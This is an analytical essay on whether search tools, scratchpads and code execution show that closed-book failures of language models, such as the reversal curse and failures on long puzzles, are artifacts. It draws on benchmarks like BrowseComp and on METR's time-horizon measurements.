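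The gains were smaller on the other two tasks. On the category questions, ordinary models did fairly well when entities of the same kind shared properties, since they could guess from other birds that an eagle has wings. Retrieval had a clearer but still modest advantage when the researchers reduced such hints. In the mazes, retrieval helped substantially, but agents still fell far short of perfect performance. A retrieved record may show where an object is, but the agent still has to work out a route and follow it over many steps.

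#### Models have to learn to use what they retrieve

In the main reversal experiment, one training sequence in eight stated a fact and its reverse together, which gave the models practice at inferring one from the other within a single text. When Lampinen and colleagues removed those sequences but kept the oracle, which put the right document in the context every time, the models mostly failed to use it. Accuracy on the missing reverses was only around 12%, and in the corresponding codebook experiment it was around 6%.

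Large language models presumably get this practice from ordinary text, which often makes a statement and later draws on it. That would explain why GPT-3 could reverse facts in its prompt without special training. But the result means that supplying the right text is not enough. The model must also have learned how to draw inferences from it, and that skill may be much weaker for unusual kinds of inference than for swapping two names.

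#### What an oracle assumes away

Lampinen and colleagues say that they deliberately sidestepped the problem of finding the right memory. Their oracle identified the relevant documents before the model had done anything. The distractors were random, so most would have had little to do with the question, whereas a search engine returns wrong documents because they resemble what the user asked for. In one version of the maze task, the oracle supplied only records from the same maze that involved the target object. The researchers found that they also had to choose records that started at or near the agent's current position.

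The experiments therefore give something like an upper limit on what retrieval can do for these models. They show that a model with the right training can draw the missing conclusion once the relevant text is in its context, but they don't measure how often a real system would find that text.

Retrieval does have one advantage over the training fixes for the reversal curse. A developer who adds reversed sentences to the training data has to decide in advance which conclusions will matter, whereas a model with retrieval can read the original document when a question comes up and draw the conclusion then.

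### Recall from weights and recall through a tool

Retrieval also removes a limit on how many facts a model can supply. In *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) proved that a model's number of weights limits how many facts it can store in them (in-weight learning), while a model of fixed size can recall an unlimited number through a tool (in-tool learning).

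A simple counting argument shows why the first limit exists. Suppose there are *N* unrelated facts, each with *V* possible values, such as the birth countries of *N* people. There are *V*<sup>*N*</sup> possible sets of facts. A model with *P* weights of *b* bits each has at most 2<sup>*bP*</sup> different settings, and it needs a different setting for each set of facts. So

*P* ≥ *N* log₂(*V*) / *b*

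For a million people, 200 countries and 16-bit weights, this gives a minimum of about 480,000 weights, which doubles if the number of people doubles. Real models need more because they don't store facts with perfect efficiency.

A model with a database doesn't face this limit. In the example in Odonnat's slides on the work (2026), the model is asked where Kim Perial was born and writes "FIND birthplace FOR Kim Perial". It has to recognise which words name the person and which name the attribute, and copy them into a query. That takes the same number of weights for a thousand people as for a billion.

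Experiments with small models matched the theory. Odonnat reports that without the tool, the model size needed to recall 95% of the facts grew in proportion to the number of facts. With the tool, the required size stopped growing past a certain number of facts. Below that number, models with the tool also started to memorise the facts, and they did badly on databases they hadn't seen. They learned to write queries that worked on any database only when they were trained on more facts. As in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, the models had to learn how to use the outside source as well as have access to it.

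The researchers also fine-tuned existing models with 135 million to eight billion weights. Teaching them new facts took many training steps and lowered their scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, whereas teaching them to use the database took few steps and largely preserved those scores.

These results concern storage and provide little evidence about reasoning. Each question named the person and the attribute, so the model knew what to look up and needed only one lookup. People rarely give search agents questions in this form.

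### Questions built backwards from the answer

Finding the right query is much harder in BrowseComp, a benchmark OpenAI published in 2025. Each of its 1,266 questions was written by starting from an answer and working backwards to a set of clues. One question asks for the name of a learning institution that held a three-day event in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003, among other details. The answer is short and easy to check but hard to find.

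Such questions resemble the inverse search task that Allen-Zhu and Li's models failed, which listed facts about a person and asked for the name. The index works well for a clue like "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", which appears on few pages, but less well for a graduation ceremony in 2003, which appears on thousands and which the right page may describe in other words. An agent therefore has to decide which clue to search for first, propose candidates, and check them against the remaining clues.

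*BrowseMaster* (2025) collects early scores, together with results for the search agent that gives the paper its name:

| System | Web access | BrowseComp score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 2.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | No | 9.9% |
| WebThinker | Yes | 1.5% |
| WebDancer | Yes | 3.8% |
| BrowseMaster | Yes | 30.0% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | Yes | 51.5% |

Both reasoning and browsing seem to matter. Without the web, o1 scored far higher than GPT-4o, perhaps because its long chain of thought let it propose and check candidates, though the models also differ in other ways. o1 without the web also beat two agents that had it, which suggests that a search tool is of little use to a system that can't work out what to search for.

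BrowseMaster runs on two versions of DeepSeek-R1, so its results help separate the effect of web access from the effect of how an agent uses it. R1 scored 2.0% alone and 9.5% when it could call the search tools with simple code. Ready-made functions for running many searches at once and filtering the results raised the score to 15.0%. Adding a second R1 model to plan the search and assign subtasks raised it to 30.0%. Web access therefore added about 7.5 points, and better use of it added another 20.5. The agent's scores come from a sample of 200 questions, so small differences are unreliable. For example, adding the planner without the ready-made functions raised the score from 9.5% to 11.0%, a difference of three questions.

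The amount of computation matters too. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), OpenAI's own results for Deep Research ranged from about 10% with little computation per question to 51.5% with a great deal, though the web was the same in both cases. More computation lets an agent try more queries and follow more false leads before it gives up.

### The search engine's share and the model's share

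On the live web, a low score could mean that the model wrote poor queries or that the search engine returned poor results. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) separated these causes by replacing the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. It kept the 830 BrowseComp questions for which human annotators could confirm that the collection contained the evidence. On average, each question had about six documents with evidence and 76 distractors found by searching for parts of the question.

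They then paired each model with two retrievers, BM25 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B. BM25 is an older method that matches words. Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a neural network that turns queries and documents into vectors and returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. This lets it match text that expresses the same idea in different words.

| Model | Accuracy with BM25 | Accuracy with Qwen3 | Evidence found with Qwen3 | Searches per question with Qwen3 |
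|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 36.9% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 50.8% | 10.2 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 73.2% | 24.0 |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 79.0% | 21.7 |

Replacing BM25 with Qwen3, the better retriever, added between 14 and 21 points. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 added 41 points with BM25 and 35 with Qwen3. GPT-5 with BM25 also beat GPT-4.1 with Qwen3 by about 20 points. For these systems, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of retriever, although both mattered a great deal.

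Much of the model's contribution was in finding the evidence. With the same documents and retriever, GPT-5's searches found more than twice as much of the evidence as GPT-4.1's. GPT-5 searched more often, and probably also wrote better queries. But the comparison doesn't completely isolate search skill, because GPT-5 may have already known or suspected some of the answers and searched for them by name.

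### How much the agents already knew

Models' ability to answer questions from memory has become a serious problem for BrowseComp. *LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026) reported scores for eleven models that used the same search tools and limits. They ranged from 51.4% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 77.3% for ByteDance's Seed 2.0, with GPT-5.4 at 72.1%. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra were not yet available. The models that the researchers tested without tools could still answer between about 20% and 44.5% of the questions, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts was right.

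A comparison of two models shows what a single search score can hide:

| Measure | MiniMax M2.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, no tools, any of four attempts right | 44.5% | 20.4% |
| BrowseComp, with search, any of four attempts right | 73.0% | 69.8% |
| BrowseComp, with search, average attempt | 60.4% | 61.4% |
| Recent facts, with search, average attempt | 28.0% | 38.3% |

The two models score almost the same on BrowseComp with search, but MiniMax's closed-book score is 61% of its score with search, while DeepSeek's is only 29%. The last row comes from the paper's new benchmark, also called LiveBrowseComp. Each of its 335 questions depends on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days, such as the disclosure of a software flaw. No model scored above 2% on it without tools. DeepSeek, which had gained more from search on the old questions, did clearly better than MiniMax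 on the new ones.

All eleven models did worse on the new benchmark, where the best score was GPT-5.4's 43.2%. The drop is 25 to 40 points according to the paper's abstract, but 14 to 36 in its results. The new questions don't seem harder to answer by searching, since people who used only web search solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones.

*LiveBrowseComp* attributes the high closed-book scores mainly to the broad knowledge models pick up in training. Some models may also have seen BrowseComp questions or answers. MiniMax M2.5 did best without tools, although it is the smallest of the open models in the study, with 230 billion weights against DeepSeek V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion. That would be surprising if the score reflected only general knowledge, which usually grows with size. Which explanation is right matters little for measuring search, because in both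 cases the model has the answer before it searches.

The researchers also argued that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses. They took the *BrowseComp-Plus* collection and removed every document that supported the right answer. Six models that had averaged 26.1% without tools averaged 6.2% when they searched what was left. MiniMax fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

This experiment shows that search can make answers worse when it returns only misleading documents. It is weaker evidence that agents can't discover anything. On the real web, an agent is sensible to drop a guess when a long search finds no support for it, but the experiment removed exactly the documents that would have justified keeping the guess. The models also scored 28–43% on recent facts, which they could hardly have known beforehand, so that score must come almost entirely from what they found.

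### What retrieval leaves to the model

An agent still has to choose its queries. *LiveBrowseComp* traced the key information in each query to its first appearance and found that, for every model in this analysis, more than half of the queries started from the model's own reasoning rather than from a retrieved page. The researchers treat this as a flaw. It is partly unavoidable, because BrowseComp's clues are too vague to use as search terms and the agent has to propose a candidate. But it makes the search depend heavily on what the model can recall from its weights. A model that can't recall any institution that fits the clues may never search for the right one.

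The agent also has to recognise when a document matters. The same study analysed four models and found that, after a search returned a document that supported the answer, they used that evidence within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time. Some of the unused documents may have repeated information the agent already had, but the results suggest that agents often overlook useful evidence they have retrieved.

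Noticing that a fact is relevant is harder still when nothing in the task points to it. Suppose an agent has to book a restaurant for a client, and an old email in its files mentions the client's nut allergy. A search for restaurants near the client's office won't return the email. The agent has to think of searching for dietary needs, which an index can't do for it. The benchmarks above don't test this, since every question specifies what to look for. Connections that nobody has asked about matter most for research and discovery.

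Some answers are not written in any document. One kind of question in *BrowseComp-Plus* asks how many publications an author has. The best source may be a web page that lists them without giving the number, so the model has to count them. Similarly, the facts needed to answer a two-hop question may each have their own page, with no page that combines them. Retrieval can supply the information, but the model still has to count or combine it, either in its written steps or in the forward pass that produces the answer.

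## Does success with tools refute the claim of a deficit?

Because search repairs so many closed-book failures, some researchers conclude that the failures never revealed a fault in the model. The clearest version of this argument comes from Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, a reply by three Pfizer researchers to a study in which Apple tested models on puzzles. They describe a model without tools as "an otherwise capable mind lacking the tools for action". Applied to closed-book tests in general, the argument runs:

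1. The system answers correctly when it has tools.
2. Tools are part of normal use.
3. A failure that appears only without tools is an artifact of the test.
4. Therefore, there is no deficit.

### Testing the premises

Systems do answer correctly on many tasks when they have tools, but a high score doesn't by itself show that the tools led to the correct answers or that the reasoning was thorough. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) examined six models that can call tools while they reason about images. The models often called a tool without using what it returned, and a minority of well-calibrated runs accounted for most of the gain in accuracy. *From Proof to Program* (2025) reports that tools raised final scores by up to 19.3 percentage points, but that models often relied too heavily on the tools' output and reasoned less thoroughly than they did without tools.

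Tools are also part of normal use in many products, but the model has to decide when to call a tool and what to ask of it, and it can't look those decisions up. In the restaurant example, nothing prompts the agent to search for the client's nut allergy, so it is in much the same position as a model with no search engine.

The weakest premise is that a failure seen only without tools is an artifact. An artifact is a result that comes from the method of measurement rather than the thing being measured, such as a model's failure to solve a puzzle that has no solution. In a closed-book test, however, the experimenter removes the documents to find out what the weights can do alone. An optician does the same when she asks a short-sighted patient to take off his glasses. If he can read the chart with them on, that proves he knows his letters and that the trouble lies in how his eyes focus, but it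 doesn't prove that his eyesight is normal.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion that there is no deficit follows only if the original claim was about the system with its tools. Researchers who report closed-book failures have usually claimed something else.

### Five claims in one sentence

"Models cannot do this" can be a claim about the weights, the training method, the architecture, the whole system, or understanding. Using Tom Cruise and his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, as the example:

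| Subject | What the claim says | What success with a search engine does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | This model has no stored link from Pfeiffer to Cruise | Leaves it untouched |
| Training method | Training on "A is B" does not teach "B is A" | Leaves it untouched |
| Architecture | A transformer cannot get from B to A | Refutes the claim about reversing text in the prompt, but not the one about recall |
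| Whole system | The product cannot name Pfeiffer's son | Refutes it |
| Understanding | The model does not grasp how "mother" and "son" relate | Counts against it if the model does the reversing itself |

If a model gets the link from Pfeiffer to Cruise from a web page, its success is not evidence that its weights contain the link. Failing without the page and succeeding with it is, if anything, mild evidence that the weights lack the link.

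Claims about training need evidence from training, so successful searches, however many, can't count against the claim that next-token prediction can never teach the reverse direction. Ma and colleagues' results on couples do count against it, because a model learned some reversals from a changed set of training questions.

Claims about architecture vary more. GPT-3 could reverse a fact in its prompt, so the claim that transformers can't reverse facts at all is false. A model that chains two facts in a written chain of thought likewise refutes the claim that transformers can't chain facts. Neither result affects the narrower claim that a model with a fixed number of layers can do only so much in one forward pass.

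Some critics of language models would welcome success with tools. A post on the linguistics blog Language Log called the reversal result of Berglund and colleagues one of the clearest recent arguments for "neuro-symbolic AI", which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. A language model that queries a database or runs programs is loosely such a system. If it succeeds where the model alone fails, the result fits the post's view at least as well as the view that the model had no deficit.

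Understanding is the hardest of the five to test, partly because people disagree about what the word requires. One commenter on the Language Log post thought the reversal failure was good evidence that models lack a kind of reasoning that people do routinely. But a model that can reverse "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" when the sentence is in its context has at least a working grasp of how the two relations connect, so its failure without the sentence looks more like a problem of memory. If the search engine had instead returned "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise", the model would only have had to copy a name, and its success would not be evidence of understanding.

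### Competence and performance

Linguists have a standard way to describe a failure that hides an ability. In 1965, Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, how the speaker uses it in real situations, with limited memory and frequent distractions. Most people stumble over "The cheese the rat the cat chased ate was old", although it follows ordinary rules of English grammar. With a pencil and some time, they can work out that the cat chased the rat and the rat ate the cheese. Using a pencil doesn't teach them any grammar, so they must have had the competence already.

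The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). He argued that a machine may do worse than a person because it works under different constraints, and that researchers should try to compare the two under similar ones. By that standard, we should compare a no-CoT answer with that of a person who must reply at once without notes.

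*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) borrows a related idea from child psychology. An auxiliary task demand is a feature of a test that makes it harder for reasons unrelated to the ability being measured. For example, infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they know. Removing such a demand makes a test a better measure of the ability, though not necessarily easier. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, whereas turning the sums into word problems adds a demand on reading.

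Hu and Frank tested 13 open models, with between one and 70 billion weights, using a more and a less demanding method for each ability. For grammar, the more demanding method asked the model which of two sentences was more grammatical, and the less demanding one checked which sentence the model gave the higher probability. The less demanding method generally gave better results, but its advantage shrank as models grew. This effect of size was statistically significant in three of the four areas tested. They also tested one model at ten points during its training, and the less demanding method detected its abilities earlier.

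For reversed facts, the evidence suggests that a closed-book test doesn't hide a competence in the same way. Berglund and colleagues compared probabilities, which doesn't require the model to produce an answer, and found no sign of the link. Multiple choice, another of Hu and Frank's less demanding methods, did raise scores on some reversed facts, but the printed options gave the model useful information as well as making the task less demanding.

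For two-hop questions, the answer is sometimes yes, since a model that failed on questions about the invented couples could still combine an invented fact with one it learned in pre-training.

Whether the ban on written steps is an auxiliary demand depends on what the experimenter wants to know. The ban interferes with testing whether a model can work out where Russ's spouse was born, but it is necessary for testing whether the model can do so without leaving a written trace.

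### What the aid carries

A tool can let a model show a competence it already had, or it can supply the competence. To tell which, we can ask whether the tool provides the information or performs the operation in question. If it does, the model's success is little evidence that the model has that information or can perform that operation without the tool. Otherwise, the model must have supplied that part itself.

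When an agent names Pfeiffer's son after a search, the search index has supplied the link that the weights lacked. But the index usually doesn't reverse the relation. If the page gives only the name of Cruise's mother, the model still has to infer that Cruise is Pfeiffer's son, and it deserves credit for that inference. An experimenter who wants to test whether the model can make this inference therefore needs to control which sentences the search returns.

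Suppose a model uses a calculator to find the cost of 4,817 tickets at $29.36 each. The right total is evidence that the model knew the problem called for multiplication and picked out the right numbers, which is most of what a teacher would want to test with such a question. It is not evidence that the model can multiply numbers of that size on its own, because the calculator did the multiplication.

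A scratchpad starts blank and the model writes everything on it, so if a model can answer a two-hop question with a scratchpad, both facts and the ability to combine them must have come from the weights. Written steps are therefore much better evidence of competence than search results are, although they don't show that the model can combine the facts without writing out the steps.

Some experiments give models more than a blank scratchpad. In *Thinking Isn’t an Illusion*, Song, Yue and Zhang (2025) gave models a scratchpad for long puzzles, along with human-written worked examples of the same kind of puzzle that showed which notes to keep at each step. A model could have learned from these examples what to write down, which is part of the skill of using a scratchpad.

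A prompt can also hint that some piece of knowledge is relevant without giving the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses models that can say what another person believes when asked, but don't use this when they act. The ability might be missing, it might be present but not be used unprompted, or the model might represent the other person's beliefs without any connection to how it chooses its actions. Models do better when the prompt tells them to consider what the other person thinks, which suggests that they have the ability but don't apply it unprompted. Even so, an agent that needs the hint is still limited when nobody provides one.

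### Otto's notebook

So far, this section has treated the model and its tools as separate. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a mind can include things outside the head. They imagined that Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

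Clark and Chalmers don't count everything Otto might look up as one of his beliefs. The notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, can consult it easily, and trusts its contents without checking them. He also accepted each entry as true when he wrote it down, although they are less sure that this is necessary.

A search engine meets these conditions poorly. A developer can remove it, and finding the right page may take dozens of queries. A sensible agent doesn't trust every page it finds, and the model hasn't previously accepted most of what is on the web. A file of notes that an agent writes for itself and reads at the start of every task is much closer to Otto's notebook. So even someone who agrees with Clark and Chalmers has no reason to say that a model with a browser already knows everything online.

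The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that a thing does not become part of a mind just because a mind uses it. They joked that, on Clark's view, a pencil could think that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to a mathematician. They also argued that thoughts have meaning in their own right, whereas marks in a notebook mean something only because people have agreed on what they stand for. Finally, they pointed out that human memory has features that notebooks lack, such as a tendency to recall the first and last items in a list better than the ones in the middle.

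Clark replied that nobody thinks a single neuron can believe anything either. He argued that the neuron and the notebook matter as conceivable parts of a larger system that has beliefs, and that not every part of such a system needs to have meaning in its own right. He added that a creature whose memory lacked the peculiarities of human memory could still remember things.

The reversal curse somewhat supports Adams and Aizawa's last point. A search index can find a fact from either name, while a fact stored in a model's weights may be retrievable from only one, so the two kinds of storage differ in which questions they can be used to answer. Clark could accept this and say the model and the index together have a better memory than the model alone.

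We don't have to settle this dispute to assess the argument from tools. If Clark and Chalmers are right, we may sometimes say that a model and its tools together know a fact, instead of saying that the model lacks the fact but has a useful tool. Either way, a neurologist would be right to say that Otto's brain no longer forms lasting memories, even though he has a notebook. Similarly, the whole system can know who Pfeiffer's son is even if the model alone does not.

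### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

The best-known dispute over the argument from tools concerns models that could write out a chain of thought. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable length. The models could write up to 64,000 tokens but couldn't run code.

One of the four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The researchers ran 25 attempts at each puzzle size, checked every move with a program, and counted any attempt with an illegal move as a failure.

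For the reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the results looked roughly like this:

| Puzzle | Moves required | Where it went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 5 disks | 31 | Almost always correct |
| Hanoi, 8 disks | 255 | Around move 40 or 50 |
| Hanoi, 10 disks | 1,023 | Around move 100 |
| River Crossing, 3 pairs | 11 | Around move 4 |

Other models showed similar limits. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle in 18.2% of its attempts and the nine-disk puzzle in almost none. The models also tended to write less reasoning as the puzzles became too hard, although they had plenty of tokens left. They did no better on the Tower of Hanoi even when the prompt contained the algorithm for solving it. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble both working out logical steps and carrying them out.

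#### Whether the tests were fair

Some objections had nothing to do with tools. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. Apple's researchers had included such cases and marked the models wrong for not solving them. Those failures were an artifact of the test, and the revised version of the paper leaves those cases out. The researchers maintain that their conclusion still holds because most models were already failing with three pairs.

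Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of room for their answers. At ten tokens per move, the solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks, which fits within the output limit, and about 82,000 for 13, which exceeds it. But eight disks need only about 2,600. Lawsen acknowledged that the failures start well before the limit, and suggested that models end long answers early even when they have room left. That may explain some of the unfinished answers, but not an illegal move less than a fifth of the way through.

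Khan and colleagues also suggested that small errors add up. A model that gets each move right 99.99% of the time would complete the 8,191 moves for 13 disks only 44% of the time. But the same model would solve eight disks 97% of the time, so errors that rare can't explain the collapse at that size. A higher constant error rate doesn't fit either. A first error around move 50 suggests that about one move in 50 is wrong, and at that rate a model would solve five disks only about half the time, whereas Claude almost always solved them. Each move seems to become less reliable as the number of disks grows.

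The best check on whether the output limit explains the failures comes from Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time and started each new request from the position it had reached. Gemini never had to write a long answer, yet it still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They struggled from four disks onwards, often moving disks back and forth without making progress. On River Crossing, Gemini did far better than Apple's results would suggest, reliably solving puzzles with as many as 100 pairs when the researchers used only solvable cases.

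#### What happened when the models had tools

Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. He reports "very high accuracy" but says he could not afford enough trials for a proper statistical sample. Song and colleagues let models write Python programs for all four puzzles and ran the programs for them. With these tools, reasoning models solved River Crossing and Blocks World problems that they could not solve before, and they did better than ordinary language models at every level of difficulty. Both kinds of model still failed on some problems.

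Khan and colleagues describe individual runs rather than a large sample, but these show more clearly what the tools did. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed at River Crossing with five pairs and a three-person boat, and in some runs it labeled solvable puzzles "logically impossible". With Python, it solved that puzzle, usually by writing a program that tried every possible sequence of crossings. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, also solved it with Python.

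A puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four has too many possible sequences to try them all. GPT-4o wrote a program based on a faulty shortcut, ran it, and submitted an invalid solution. The first shortcut o4-mini tried was also faulty, but the model tested the result, found the error, and switched to a method that worked.

The larger boat makes the 20-pair puzzle easier, though Khan and colleagues present it as far beyond the point where models without tools collapse. Two pairs can cross together, one pair can bring the boat back, and the same pattern works for any number of pairs. That is presumably why Gemini could solve 100 pairs with a boat for four by writing out the moves, while it had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three. The support for Khan and colleagues comes from the five-pair puzzle, which o4-mini failed without Python and solved with it.

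#### Apple's answer

In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to assess the models' reasoning, not just get correct answers. Programs for these puzzles are well known and probably appear in the training data, so a model could reproduce one from memory. The researchers compare their critics to a student who complains about doing integration by hand in a maths exam when software could do it instantly. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to learn what the student understands.

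The comparison is fair when it comes to carrying out the steps. A Python interpreter keeps track of the disks through hundreds of moves, which is exactly what the models got wrong. When the interpreter prints a correct solution, we learn nothing about whether the model could have tracked the disks itself.

But Shojaee and colleagues go too far when they say that allowing tools would reveal nothing about how well models understand problems. GPT-4o and o4-mini got different results on the 20-pair puzzle with the same interpreter. The interpreter didn't find the pattern or detect that the first plan had failed, so the difference must have come from the models.

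They also appeal to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for answering Chinese messages. His answers are good, but he doesn't understand them. Shojaee and colleagues take this to mean that a model can use tools effectively without understanding. But if the thought experiment works, it applies equally to a model that writes out every move correctly without tools, so it gives no reason to think that a test without tools is a better test of understanding.

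Their last argument is that a model that can't reliably follow a sequence of steps is unlikely to write complex code or coordinate several tools. But o4-mini wrote a working search for a puzzle it could not solve without code, which is evidence against this argument, at least for small programs.

Khan and colleagues agree with Apple's researchers that the models fail at carrying out the steps, and both groups rely on the finding that supplying the algorithm does not help. Khan and colleagues just don't think that carrying out steps without tools should count as reasoning. Success with tools refutes the claim that AI systems can't solve long puzzles of this kind, but not the finding that these models, all of which are now well behind the frontier, could not reliably follow a procedure for a few hundred steps, even when given it.

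### Reciting the alphabet backwards

People have trouble with reversal too, which might suggest that it is unfair to call this trouble a deficit in a model. According to The Decoder's *Language models know Tom Cruise's mother, but not her son*, Owain Evans, one of Berglund's co-authors, made the comparison by noting that people find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards than forwards.

To work out which letter comes before R, many people start a few letters earlier and recite "O, P, Q, R" in their heads. GPT-4 did something similar with Bible verses. Nobody would say that a person who needs this trick doesn't understand that Q comes before R, so the analogy is a good reply to anyone who treats the reversal curse as proof that models understand nothing.

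The alphabet is not a very close match for the experiments, however, because children learn it by heart as a long sequence in one direction, while the invented celebrities involved a single link between a name and a description. When psychologists have people memorise pairs of words, people generally recall the first word from the second about as well as the second from the first. People often struggle to come up with a name from a description, so they might well show some gap on the invented celebrities, but it would be surprising if they scored zero in one direction after learning the other well. The alphabet is also not a good example of the problem in models. When a commenter on the Language Log post gave ChatGPT the letters Z, Y, X and W and asked it to continue, it recited the rest correctly. Its training data probably contained the alphabet backwards many times.

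People can also reduce the problem by practising a fact in the direction they will need. Someone who reads that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, and expects a question about Pfeiffer later, can repeat to herself that Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise, and may remember it for years. A language model in ordinary training has no chance to reverse a sentence and learn from the result. It can write the reversed sentence when the original is in its context, but doing so doesn't change its weights.

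A developer who trains a model on reversed text is doing the rehearsing for the model. If a system routinely reversed whatever it read and trained on the result, without a person choosing the sentences, it would come much closer to what people do. Its weights would then contain the link from Pfeiffer to Cruise, so it could pass the closed-book test.

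## What closed-book limits predict about agents

A manager deciding whether to give a job to an agent cares more about whether the job will get done than about what the model's weights contain. Suppose she knows the underlying model fails a closed-book test, such as naming Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son or chaining two facts without written steps. The agent's success with a search engine doesn't refute that finding, but she still has to decide whether the finding should lower her expectations of the agent.

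### The case for ignoring closed-book failures

Agents became much better at long tasks while most models remained poor at answering without written steps. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI-testing nonprofit METR, reports 50% time horizons for agents. These work like the no-CoT horizon, except that the agent may write out steps and use tools. By May 2026 the longest was at least 16 hours, for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5's no-CoT horizon was about 3 minutes. If agents depended heavily on what a model can do without written steps, we would not expect models of that generation to have such long agent horizons.

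The difference is expected because an agent's written steps and searches put most of what a closed-book test withholds into its context. Closed-book scores can also poorly predict how well an agent searches. For example, MiniMax M2.5 beat DeepSeek V4 Pro from memory but did worse than it on recent facts.

### What the two horizons measure

Dividing 16 hours by 3 minutes doesn't show that written steps and tools make a model 320 times more capable, because the two figures come from different models and different tasks. METR lists GPT-5.5 among the models for which it has no horizon. METR uses over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, while the 3 minutes comes from questions with one-token answers, many of them puzzles or science questions. Nobody could run METR's longer tasks in the no-CoT condition, since a model can't debug a complex system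 by emitting one token.

Even if the tasks matched and the 16 hours were exact, the ratio could be anything from about 15 to over 1,100, because the 95% interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 0.84 to 62 minutes.

A minute of human work isn't a fixed unit of difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated METR's horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If immediate answers follow the same pattern, which nobody has shown, the rise from GPT-5.5's 3 minutes to the 15 to 40 minutes estimated for GPT-6 Astra was easier than it looks.

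METR's horizons also depend on which tasks it includes and whom it times. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that when METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's working times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon, because the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

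METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the suite it used in May. "At least 16 hours" therefore reflects the suite's limit, much as Astra ran out of no-CoT tasks. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

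The horizons probably overstate what agents can do at work. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check, and a two-hour task is one that would take two hours for a new hire rather than someone who already knows the project. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026, agents doing the company's own research succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and on 35% of tasks of four to eight hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

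The gap is wider at higher reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that agents complete tasks 80% of the time when the tasks are about nine minutes long inside Google and 16 minutes long inside OpenAI. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview at the same success rate was 4 hours. Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools, so those problems don't explain the whole difference.

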